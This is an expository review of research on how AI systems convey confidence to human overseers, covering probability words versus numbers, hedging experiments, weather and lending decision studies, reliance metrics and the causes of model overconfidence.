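Even if a developer chooses words that readers translate into the right number, the wording can still sway their decisions, because a phrase like "some possibility" works partly as a recommendation. Suppose an AI doing code review is 30% confident in each of two changes. If it writes "there's a chance this is right" about one and "it's doubtful that this is right" about the other, the human reviewer could accept the first and reject the second.

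Negative words are also harder to interpret. In Wintle and colleagues' data, people's best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely". *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that Teigen and colleagues found people most often associate "unlikely" and "improbable" with things that never happen. For example, people took an "improbable" exam grade to be one that no student had received, rather than one that only a few had. An overseer who reads "a fault is unlikely" this way has no reason to check for one.

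The severity of an outcome can also change how people read a word. They may take "unlikely" to mean one probability for an infection and another for a death. This is a mistake in the cost-loss model, which already accounts for severity in the loss L, separately from the probability p. Suppose a reviewer reads "a fault is unlikely" as 10% when the fault would misplace a button but as 20% when it would delete customer records. The greater loss from deleted records already lowers the probability at which she should check. If she also raises her probability estimate, she counts severity twice and checks too often. An AI can cause the same confusion by using a stronger word for a worse outcome, so it should state the probability of a fault and its consequences separately.

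### What language models mean by the words

The probability behind "likely" when a model writes it matters as much as how a reader interprets the word. Recent studies appear to disagree about what that probability is.

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared how 123 surveyed people and several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, interpret 17 phrases for probability. The models were given statements such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked how probable each one was. GPT-4's median matched the human median for "almost certain" and "about even", but differed by 15 points for "likely" and 10 for "probable". The version later published in *npj Complexity* found significant differences for 13 of the 17 phrases. *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough* (Ballon, April 2026), an account from the researchers' university, reports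 that people took "likely" to mean a probability of about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it closer to four-fifths.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) found that language models interpret probability words much as people do. The study tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model was given 11 words or phrases, one at a time and outside any sentence, and assigned each a number on a scale where 0, 50 and 100 were explained. The human benchmark combined 20 older studies. The models ranked the words in the same order as people and matched them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged 51% among models and 37% among people. Some people take "possible" to mean almost zero and others almost 50%, which is a good reason to avoid it.

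These results conflict less than they seem to. Tang and colleagues tested each phrase for any detectable difference, and a gap of 5 points could count as one. Petridis and colleagues looked mainly at the shape of the whole scale, and also found that models give somewhat higher numbers than people for both positive and negative words. Most of the models they tested were also newer.

The prompts differed too. Tang and colleagues asked for the model's own probability estimate, using sentences such as one about whether a film festival attracts a large audience. The answer could therefore reflect the model's beliefs about film festivals as well as its reading of the uncertainty word. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed that such beliefs affect the numbers models give. They asked ten models how probable a named speaker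 considered a statement, such as that her boss has two pets. Seven of the ten gave human-like numbers. But when the statement was a checkable claim, the models' numbers depended on whether it was true, much more than people's did.

Overseers who read an AI's summary of someone else's findings may be misled about how certain those findings are. Belem and colleagues had ChatGPT write headlines for two passages in which scientists called a claim "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between early vaccination and a higher risk of autism. These headlines are arguably better science, but they misreport what the scientists said. Similarly, if a tester calls a bug "probable", a reviewer who reads only the AI's summary may get the AI's judgment of how likely the bug is instead of the tester's.

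These experiments mostly measured how models interpret uncertainty words, but overseers depend on how models choose them. Petridis and colleagues tested both by giving a model a number, asking for a matching word, and then asking in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's final number was within 4.5 points of the starting number on average. Four of the smaller models had average errors above 25 points, the error they would have had by always answering 50.

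Even a model that translates perfectly between words and numbers may not be right 80% of the time when it writes "likely". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, therefore ignored what models take the words to mean and looked at how often their answers were right. Their method, VOCAL, prompts a model to include phrases of uncertainty in its answers and then finds the number for each phrase that best predicts whether the answer is correct. If each answer contains one phrase, and k of the n answers with that phrase are right, the best-fitting number is k/n. VOCAL also pulls the numbers for similar phrases together, because rare phrases give unstable estimates. These are some of its results for GPT-4o on science questions:

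| Phrase | What people take it to mean | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

Relying on the individual values would be unwise. A value of zero for "likely" would mean that every answer GPT-4o called likely was wrong, which is plausible only if it used the word just a few times in the 300 questions used for fitting. "Can" and "reasonable to assume" received exactly the same value as "very likely", which also suggests that the values were based on little data. The method for grouping similar phrases may not help, because it compares short sequences that the phrases share, presumably of letters, and by that measure "likely" is much closer to "unlikely" than to "probable".

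Applying the numbers to new questions gives a sounder result. When Duan and colleagues scored GPT-4o's phrases on school mathematics using the values people assign to them, the AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing, because the answers that sounded more confident were right slightly less often. With the fitted values, the AUROC rose to about 0.6. A model can thus interpret "likely" as people do and still use the word for answers that are right far less or far more often than people would expect.

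### What a mismatch costs

Suppose a model writes "this change is likely right" when its calibrated confidence is 80%, and the reviewer takes "likely" to mean 65%, a gap about the size of the one Ballon reports for GPT-4. A check takes 20 minutes and finds any fault, and a missed fault wastes 80 minutes, so she should check only if the chance of a fault is above 20/80, or 25%. The chance is actually 20%, so she should accept the change, but she thinks it is 35%, so she checks. Accepting would have wasted 0.20 × 80 = 16 minutes on average, so the misunderstanding wastes an average of 4 minutes per change, or 400 minutes over a hundred such changes.

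Misreading "likely" as less than 80% can also help a reviewer if the model is overconfident. Suppose only 65% of the changes it calls "likely" to be right are right. Accepting one then loses her 0.35 × 80 = 28 minutes on average, and she saves 8 minutes by checking instead. Teaching her that "likely" means 80% would make her decisions worse. The developer should find out how often such changes are right before deciding what to tell her.

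The reviewer's decision can also depend on whether the AI says how likely a change is to be right or how likely it is to be faulty. In the human benchmark that Petridis and colleagues used, the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%, so a reviewer who takes "likely" to mean 65% would take "unlikely" to mean 20%. For her, "This change is likely right" would imply a 35% chance of a fault, while "a fault is unlikely" would imply 20%. If she checks changes only when the chance of a fault is above 25%, she would check after the first sentence and accept after the second.

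This gap may be smaller for some readers, since the two averages in Wintle and colleagues' experiment added up to 102%. But always describing the same event avoids the problem and has no downside.

### What hedging does to decisions

Models also hedge with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", which don't correspond to any particular probability. A hedge can make an overseer reject more of the AI's answers in general, or it can help her tell right answers from wrong ones. Either might reduce over-reliance, but if she rejects more answers in general, she will also reject more right ones.

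In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One group saw no hedges. For a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for a third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

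People who saw no hedges agreed with 81% of the AI's answers, and 64% of their own final answers were correct. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 75% and accuracy rose to 73%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant. People with no AI at all did best, at 74%. An exploratory analysis shows the share of final answers that were correct, separately for the questions that the AI got right and wrong:

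| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 48% |

A first-person hedge lowered acceptance of right answers by 3 percentage points and of wrong answers by 8. An impersonal hedge lowered them by 12 and 15 points. Both hedges mostly made people accept fewer answers overall, though people also became slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The hedges were random, so this improvement can't have come from the hedges themselves. It probably came from extra checking, because people in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the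 others. They also seem to have been warier of wrong answers that had no hedge. They got 44% of those questions right, compared with 33% for people whose AI never hedged.

The AI in Kim and colleagues' study was wrong half the time, which favors any intervention that makes people accept fewer of its answers. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, first-person hedges would improve their accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time, and impersonal hedges only if it was right less than about 57% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, first-person hedges would lower people's accuracy by about 2 percentage points and impersonal ones by about 9.

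Even with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the first-person hedge would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer were more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one. These figures are rough, and people would presumably learn to trust a better AI more.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested hedges that appeared only when the AI was wrong. In the study, 210 people watched recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks one and places it on a board the person can't see. Participants decided whether they would accept the AI's choice. With the AI's original messages, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and couldn't tell them from right ones. When every message also included a precise description of the chosen piece, and those about wrong placements included a hedge, participants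 accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of right ones.

People sorted right answers from wrong ones much better here than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but Poelitz and colleagues had placed the hedges using the correct answers, which no working system has. When they placed the hedges using the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors barely better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.55), people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. They conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Wording also has limits, since people accepted 36% of the hedged placements even when a hedge meant that the placement was certainly wrong.

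### Longer answers sound more confident

An AI's answer can affect an overseer's confidence even if it contains no words of probability. Petridis and colleagues summarise experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who compared language models' actual accuracy with people's estimates of it. People consistently overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations also made people more confident, whether or not the answers were more accurate.

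Longer explanations thus raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, just as random hedges lower it. Length could also counteract hedges that reflect the AI's actual confidence. An AI that writes "this is probably right" followed by four paragraphs of reasoning may leave a reviewer more confident than one that writes only those words. Developers could reduce the problem by keeping explanations about equally long at every level of confidence and letting the reviewer ask for more. The shortest answer isn't always the best, though, because an explanation may contain evidence that helps the reviewer find the fault.

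### The case for words, the case for numbers, and both together

The usual argument for words is that they are easy to read and fit naturally into a sentence, whereas a user may overlook a number displayed beside it. Words also avoid false precision. If a developer has tested only a few dozen similar cases, "73%" is more precise than the evidence supports, and saying "likely" is arguably more honest.

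Some uncertainties may not be expressible as a number. *Beyond Quantification* gives the example of a physician wondering whether it is appropriate to document possible domestic abuse. Part of her doubt is about what she ought to do, and knowing how often answers are right would not settle that.

An imprecise estimate can still be given in numbers, such as "between 60% and 85%", which shows how imprecise it is. With "likely", the reader has to guess both the probability and its margin of error. Numbers are also easier to check against outcomes, so people can find out whether a source is calibrated. They allow finer distinctions too. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters can usefully distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, while people asked to list words for probability produce only five or six.

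Reluctance to use numbers can fade with practice. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit added figures to its judgements, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues recount that its analysts resisted at first because they feared readers would think the numbers came from scientific measurement. They grew used to the figures, which also drew more attention to their judgements.

An overseer with an action threshold should be given a number, because she needs one to compare with the threshold. A word with its official range doesn't always provide one. On the American scale, "likely (55–80%)" implies a 20–45% chance of error. If her threshold for checking is a 25% chance of error, she could understand the phrase perfectly and still not know whether to check. The brackets should contain the estimate for this answer, with its own margin of error if it is imprecise, rather than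 the range for the word.

When uncertainty is given in both words and numbers, their order also matters. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which Jenkins and colleagues compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". When "unlikely" stood alone or came first, people more often chose outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. When the number stood alone, most answers were too low. The answers fell about evenly above and below the correct one only when the number came before the word.

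An AI that is 80% confident should therefore write something like "80% likely to be right", putting the number first and always giving the chance that the answer is right. This recommendation is only about understanding, because Jenkins and colleagues and Wintle and colleagues measured what people took the phrases to mean, not whether they then checked the answers that needed checking.

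## Does seeing a probability lead to better decisions?

An overseer can fully understand a probability and still make a bad decision. Researchers have measured how people act on probabilities for longer in weather forecasting than in AI, and some of the most detailed experiments use a computer game about icy roads. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports three of these experiments, supervised by Susan Joslyn at the University of Washington, with a task adapted from earlier work by Roulston and colleagues.

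### Salting the roads

Each player manages a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice for 120 winter nights. The player sees a forecast of the overnight low, rates how much she trusts it, and decides whether to salt. Salting costs $1,000. Not salting costs nothing unless the temperature falls to 32°F or below, in which case the penalty is $6,000. She then learns the actual temperature. The budget is $36,000 a month, so a player who salts every night ends the game with $24,000. LeClerc paid players one real dollar for every $1,000 above that.

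This is the cost-loss model with C = $1,000 and L = $6,000. The action threshold is 1,000/6,000, or about 17%, so a player should salt whenever the chance of freezing is 17% or more.

In the first experiment, 304 students played with one of four kinds of forecast. One gave only the expected low temperature. Of the other three, one added the chance of freezing as a percentage, one added the same chance as a number of days out of 100, and one added advice from a fictional computer system. The system recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%, so a player who always followed the advice would have played perfectly, but the advice came with no explanation of this rule.

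LeClerc scored decisions by their expected cost, because actual earnings depend partly on luck. A player who leaves the roads untreated at a 40% chance of freezing is charged 0.4 × $6,000 = $2,400, even if the night stays warm. These are the results for players who started with the more accurate forecasts:

| What the forecast added to the temperature | Average nightly cost above the best possible | Trust (1 to 5) | Salted when the chance was 10–16% | Failed to salt when it was 17–23% |
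|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.1 | 30% | 51% |
| Advice | $293 | 2.2 | 22% | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.6 | 10% | 65% |
| Days out of 100 | $205 | 2.8 | 21% | 54% |

Both forms of probability led to significantly better decisions and more trust than the temperature alone, and the two forms worked about equally well. Advice made no significant difference to decisions or trust. When the chance was just above the threshold and the advice was to salt, players ignored it on about half the nights.

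Players who saw the percentage were the worst at salting on those nights, but their mistakes there cost little. At a 20% chance of freezing, leaving the roads untreated costs $1,200 on average, only $200 more than salting. At a 50% chance, it costs $2,000 more than salting. Players who saw a probability salted more often on the dangerous nights, which saved more money than the smaller mistakes lost.

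The players who saw a probability seem to have set their thresholds for salting too high. Only two of the 155 described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Those who reported a threshold gave an average of 31% if they saw percentages and 27 days out of 100 if they saw frequencies. Experience may have encouraged this, since when the chance of freezing is 20%, there is no freeze on four nights out of five.

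In the second experiment, LeClerc tried to make the advice more persuasive by telling some players how the system calculated its threshold and others that its advice would benefit them in the long run even if it often looked wrong. Neither explanation significantly improved decisions or trust. The advice itself did reduce mistakes near the threshold, from 41% of nights to about 35%, but mistakes there were less consequential.

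In the third experiment, players who received advice with a percentage or a frequency beat those who saw only a temperature, by $87 and $67 a night respectively. LeClerc concludes that combining advice with a probability keeps the benefits of both. The evidence for this is thin, because no group in that experiment saw a probability without advice. Players given both also failed to salt just above the threshold about as often as players given neither. The website PreventionWeb reports a further finding from the university on false alarms, that warnings work best when they include a probability.

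Seeing a probability did not help players who started with less accurate forecasts, who made up about half the sample. The players it did help still did slightly worse than if they had ignored the forecast and salted every night. On the more accurate forecasts, perfect play cost $924 a night and salting every night cost $1,000. LeClerc's figures imply that players who saw a percentage spent about $1,015 a night, and players who saw only a temperature spent about $1,064. The percentage therefore removed most of the gap between players and the rule of always salting.

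### How strong is the weather evidence?

Ripberger and colleagues reviewed 327 studies in work later published in a journal as *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*. Their main conclusions are that ordinary people can understand and use probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that probabilities presented this way generally improve decisions. They rated each study on how well it established cause and effect, how far its results would generalise and how relevant it was to weather. Studies of whether people understand and benefit from probabilities scored among the highest, and studies of probability words scored low.

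Ripberger and colleagues cite 15 studies for the claim that probabilities do better than single-value forecasts. They counted a study in favour if people made better decisions, trusted the forecast more or understood it better, so some of the 15 may not show better decisions. Joslyn is an author of eight, so the evidence depends heavily on one laboratory. Mylne (2023), in *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, reaches the same conclusions for the Met Office, Britain's weather service, but draws heavily on Ripberger and colleagues, so it adds little independent support.

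These studies also make it easy for a probability to improve decisions, because the players have no other way to learn the chance of freezing. With a forecast of 35°F, it could be 10% or 40%. An overseer who sees an AI's answer, however, can often form her own opinion of it.

### Why an AI's confidence often adds less

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions with calibrated confidence, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Its confidence in its chosen answer can't be below 50%, or it would have chosen the other one. An overseer with no extra information should therefore accept every answer, whether the AI is 55% or 95% confident, so seeing the confidence can't improve her decisions. In the salting game, by contrast, the chance of freezing ranged from 10% to 51% and the threshold was inside that range, so the probability could change the correct decision.

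Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested a similar situation. In their study, 72 people recruited online guessed from eight facts in old census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After each guess, they chose whether to keep it or use the AI's prediction, which half of them could not see. They gained 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half of the 72 participants also saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar individuals.

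In one experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence chose its prediction more often when that confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see it chose the prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Zhang and colleagues call this better trust calibration, but it did not make final answers significantly more accurate. The AI was right 75% of the time and people on their own 65%. When the AI's confidence was high, people usually agreed with it already, so there were few answers to correct. When its confidence was low, people found the case hard too, and their own guesses were no better than the AI's. The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight versions, so it could have missed a small improvement.

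Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing the AI's confidence might help more if the human and the AI knew different things. They gave some participants a fact the AI lacked, the marital status of the person each prediction was about, but it made no clear difference. The test was weak because adding that fact to the AI raised its accuracy on ordinary cases only from 83% to 84%.

The AI's accuracy can also determine whether showing its confidence helps or hurts. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. Each person worked with an AI that was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. Some saw its confidence in every category as shades of green, while others saw only its first choice.

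Showing the AI's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate AI, lowered them by 23% with the least accurate, and had no significant effect with the middle one. If people were right 80% of the time without seeing the confidence, they would be right about 82% of the time with the most accurate AI's confidence shown and 75% with the least accurate AI's. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the least accurate AI's confidence was misleading, because it was also the worst calibrated. But the green shades used to show confidence also revealed the AI's second and third choices, which the plain display hid, so the confidence may not have caused the whole effect.

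Telling people how accurate an AI is overall may not be enough either. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers, they were right only 50% of the time. If the AI's accuracy on these tasks was close to 76%, they would have done much better by accepting every answer. They were less likely to adopt a conflicting AI answer when they were confident in their own, and the odds fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence.

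### What experts use instead

Most participants in these experiments were novices. Experts may have better evidence than a percentage, as *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found with 23 experienced quiz players. In one part of a quiz competition, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then settled on a final answer. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted what the players said had persuaded them.

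Participants cited agreement between the AIs as the reason for 55% of their decisions, their own knowledge for 35% and the confidence scores for 2%. They were right in 52% of the decisions they based on the scores. The scores came from different systems and weren't comparable. On one question, one AI answered "carbon" with 93% confidence and the other answered "nitrogen", which was correct, with 87% confidence.

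The teams still raised their accuracy from 43% on their first answers to 82% on their final ones. An AI picked at random was right 59% of the time, and always picking a right AI answer when there was one would have scored 78%. The teams beat both, which is complementarity in the strict sense, but confidence scores contributed almost nothing to this result. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question did make teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

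Agreement with an AI could mislead teams. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of the two AIs gave the same answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

Medical professionals seem to benefit more from information about uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations with no, moderate or high amounts of uncertainty information. Both moderate and high amounts helped people understand the AI more accurately and use it with less mental effort, and these changes were associated with more appropriate reliance. Jaki and colleagues recommend the moderate amount. But their experiment doesn't establish that better understanding caused better reliance, because they randomly assigned the information, not people's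 understanding of the AI. People who understood the AI better may also have been better at diagnosis.

### Rejecting a confident accusation

People may reject an AI's answer partly because of what accepting it would mean. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines were truthful, with advice from a fictional lie detector. Some people learned that the detector was 54% accurate and others that it was 89% accurate, and its verdicts were right about that often. Both the detector and the people gave their verdicts on a 100-point scale from confident lie to confident truth.

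When the detector classified an account as a lie, people's answers were on average 19 points closer to the truthful end of the scale than its rating. When it classified an account as truthful, their answers were 5 points closer to the lying end. The higher the detector's confidence that an account was a lie, the further people's answers were from its rating. People with the more accurate detector separated lies from truths with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone.

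The AUROC shows that people made good verdicts worse, but it is less clear that high confidence made them less willing to accept a verdict. Someone who ignored the detector and always answered in the middle of the scale would also be furthest from its most confident verdicts. Loconte and colleagues paired the accounts with confidence levels at random, so a low-confidence accusation was as likely to be right as a high-confidence one. People had no reason to treat the two differently, but they had good reason to accept both from the 89% detector.

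One explanation Loconte and colleagues discuss is that people face social consequences for calling someone a liar. An overseer who thinks a false accusation is worse than a missed lie should require stronger evidence before accusing anyone. But this wouldn't explain the whole loss. If people had moved every answer the same distance towards "truthful", the accounts would have stayed in the same order from least to most believable, and the AUROC would not have changed. More likely, people often overruled the detector in the wrong cases.

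### Comparing people with an ideal user

An overseer can do badly with an AI because she follows it too often, too rarely, or in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these causes by comparing her with an ideal user who has the same information. The method assumes that she forms her own answer before seeing the AI's, then chooses between the two. Her reliance level is the share of disagreements in which she chooses the AI's answer.

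The comparison uses four scores:

- The baseline, R₀, is what she would score by always following the AI or always following herself, whichever is better.
- The benchmark, R, is what an ideal user would score by choosing the better answer in each case, given the information available.
- The restricted benchmark, Rₘ, is the best score an ideal user could get while following the AI exactly as often as the overseer did.
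- B is the overseer's actual score.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that choosing case by case could add. Guo and colleagues express both kinds of loss as a share of it:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Here "discrimination" is the overseer's ability to tell when the AI's answer is better than hers, rather than a property of the AI's confidence.

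Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree about whether each of 100 code changes is faulty, so exactly one of them is right each time. The display marks the AI's confidence as high, medium or low, and for simplicity that is the only useful information about who is right. When the AI's confidence is low, it is right in only 30% of disagreements, because the reviewer often has information that the AI lacks.

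| AI's confidence | Disagreements | AI is right | Ideal user follows the AI | Ideal user limited to 50 | Reviewer follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 36 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Medium | 30 | 18 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Low | 30 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 63 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| **Correct decisions** | | | **75** | **71** | **59** |

The reviewer would make 63 correct decisions if she always followed the AI and 37 if she always followed her own judgment, so the baseline is 63. The ideal user makes 75. The reviewer makes 59, assuming she chooses at random within each level of confidence.

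Choosing case by case when to follow the AI could add at most 75 − 63 = 12 correct decisions. Her reliance loss is (75 − 71)/12, or 0.33, and her discrimination loss is (71 − 59)/12, or 1. The two losses sum to more than 1 because she did worse than the baseline. Three-quarters of her total loss came from following the AI in the wrong cases.

Her manager might notice only that she followed the AI 50 times instead of 70, and urge her to trust it more. If she then accepted 20 more of its answers, chosen at random from those she had rejected, she would get about 61 right, still fewer than if she always followed it. She would gain more from learning to use the three labels.

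The method can also show in advance whether a display is worth testing. If the benchmark is barely above the baseline, even an ideal user would gain little from choosing case by case, so an experiment that finds no improvement is weak evidence about how people use confidence. This may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was more accurate than people on average at every level of confidence.

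An overseer may also find an answer that neither she nor the AI began with. Gor and colleagues found that in 5.5% of cases a quiz team reached the right answer when neither the team nor the AIs had it at first. A reviewer might do the same by running another test.

### When less information works better

Real people may make worse decisions when given more information, although an ideal user never would. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged 50 real loan applications, in five sets of ten, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. An AI estimated the chance that each applicant would repay on time. In three of the sets, specialists saw only whether this estimate was above or below a cut-off.

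| What specialists saw with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| The exact score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 67% |

Specialists would have been right 66% of the time by approving every application, and 82% of the time by using the exact score perfectly. They did not decide significantly better with the exact score than with no AI. With the 50% cut-off, they were right 4 percentage points more often than with the exact score, or about 3 points after adjusting for differences between applications, and they took about 3 seconds less per decision.

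Removing information can help people who give the AI too little weight. Suppose a specialist reads a loan application, puts the chance of repayment at 35%, and averages her estimate with the AI's. If the AI's score is 60%, her average is 47.5% and she refuses the loan. If she learns only that the score is above 50%, and 80% of such applicants repay, her average is 57.5% and she approves it. Approving is the right decision, because the AI's score already reflects everything in the application and her estimate adds nothing.

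The cut-off has to be in the right place. If it were 70%, the same applicant would be grouped with people whose scores were as low as 10%, and the specialist would have more reason to refuse. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best cut-off is usually close to the score at which someone with no other information would change her decision. Here that score was 50%, because wrongly approving a loan and wrongly refusing one cost the same. If the costs were unequal, that score would change and the cut-off would move with it.

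This result conflicts with LeClerc's, whose advice also reduced a probability to two messages at the correct threshold but didn't significantly improve decisions. One likely reason is that his system's advice to salt usually appeared wrong. Because the threshold was 17%, it didn't freeze on most nights when the system recommended salt, whereas a loan applicant with a score above 50% usually repays. The loan specialists also knew the threshold and how the AI had performed, while LeClerc's players at first knew neither the threshold nor the reason for it. That probably matters less, since explaining the threshold in his second experiment made little difference.

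Overseeing a fairly reliable AI is more like the salting decision than the lending decision, because a reviewer whose threshold for checking is 10% should check many changes that turn out to be sound. A display that says only "check this" will therefore often seem wrong to her. The loan experiment was also well suited to coarsening the probability, because everyone faced the same costs and nobody knew anything that the AI didn't. If one reviewer has a threshold of 10% and another has a threshold of 30%, both can use a score of 20%, but a single cut-off would mislead one of them.

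Individual cut-offs might help with that. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing each specialist's display based on their past decisions would add another 2.5 percentage points, but they have not tested this. Asking specialists which display they want may not work as well. Of the 45 who chose a cut-off over the exact score or no AI, only 31% had done best with a cut-off. With only ten decisions per display, though, luck must have influenced which display appeared best for each specialist.

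### When a probability helps

A probability is most useful when it tells the overseer something she doesn't already know. Most experiments on AI confidence ask people to choose between the AI's answer and their own after they have studied the case, but a code reviewer often has to decide which of many unread changes to check. She has no opinion of them yet, and missing a fault is much worse than doing an extra check, so the difference between 85% and 95% confidence can change whether a check is worthwhile. In these respects she is closer to a player in the salting game than to someone guessing incomes, and seeing the AI's confidence might help her more than the AI experiments suggest, though none of them tested this directly.

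Besides the probability, a reviewer needs to know how serious each kind of mistake would be, and telling her may not be enough. LeClerc's players knew the price of salt and the size of the penalty, but hardly any worked out the probability above which salting was worthwhile. A display could calculate this threshold and show it beside the probability: "15% chance of a fault; checking is worthwhile above 10%." If the consequences are different for her, she can then see why the recommendation doesn't suit her, which the advice alone wouldn't show.

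Finally, people need to see how their decisions turn out. The quiz teams saw how their AIs performed during play, and when the AIs disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. LeClerc's players also saw every outcome, but they kept failing to salt when the probability was just above the threshold. When the threshold is low, taking the risk usually works out, so single outcomes are a poor guide.

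Totals would be more informative. A monthly summary could compare the time a reviewer lost to faults in changes she didn't check with the time she would have spent checking those changes. Someone would have to find the faults, for example by later checking a random sample of the changes she accepted unchecked.

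## What happens when the stated confidence is wrong?

A reviewer can use an AI's stated confidence well only if that confidence is roughly accurate, and language models tend to be overconfident. Developers can correct the stated confidence if they know how far off it is. Otherwise, the reviewer has to notice that it is wrong, and experiments suggest that reviewers usually don't notice.

### Why models become overconfident

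A language model's token probabilities are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its penalty for each prediction is −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that a certain phrase is followed by one word 60% of the time and by another 40% of the time. The model's average penalty is 0.98 if it gives the first word a probability of 90%, but 0.67 if it gives it 60%, so training pushes the probability towards 60%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make this argument in general form in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for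 good answers.

Rewarding a model for right answers during training can distort its token probabilities and the agreement between its samples, as well as the percentages it states. Suppose a model can give answer A, which has a 60% chance of being right, or answer B, which has a 40% chance, and it earns one point if it is right. If it gives A with probability q, it earns 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) points on average, which is highest when q = 1. Training therefore pushes the probability of giving A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. If you then sampled the model ten times, all ten answers would agree.

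Experiments on small open models show the effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics became more accurate but also more confident in its wrong answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in a 4-billion-parameter model, and found that a further round of training on example answers restored its calibration. Another remedy is to train the model on its Brier score, which is best when the model states its actual chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards and found that models were most overconfident when rewarded only for correctness, and well calibrated with a Brier-type reward. It is unclear how well these remedies work on the largest models.

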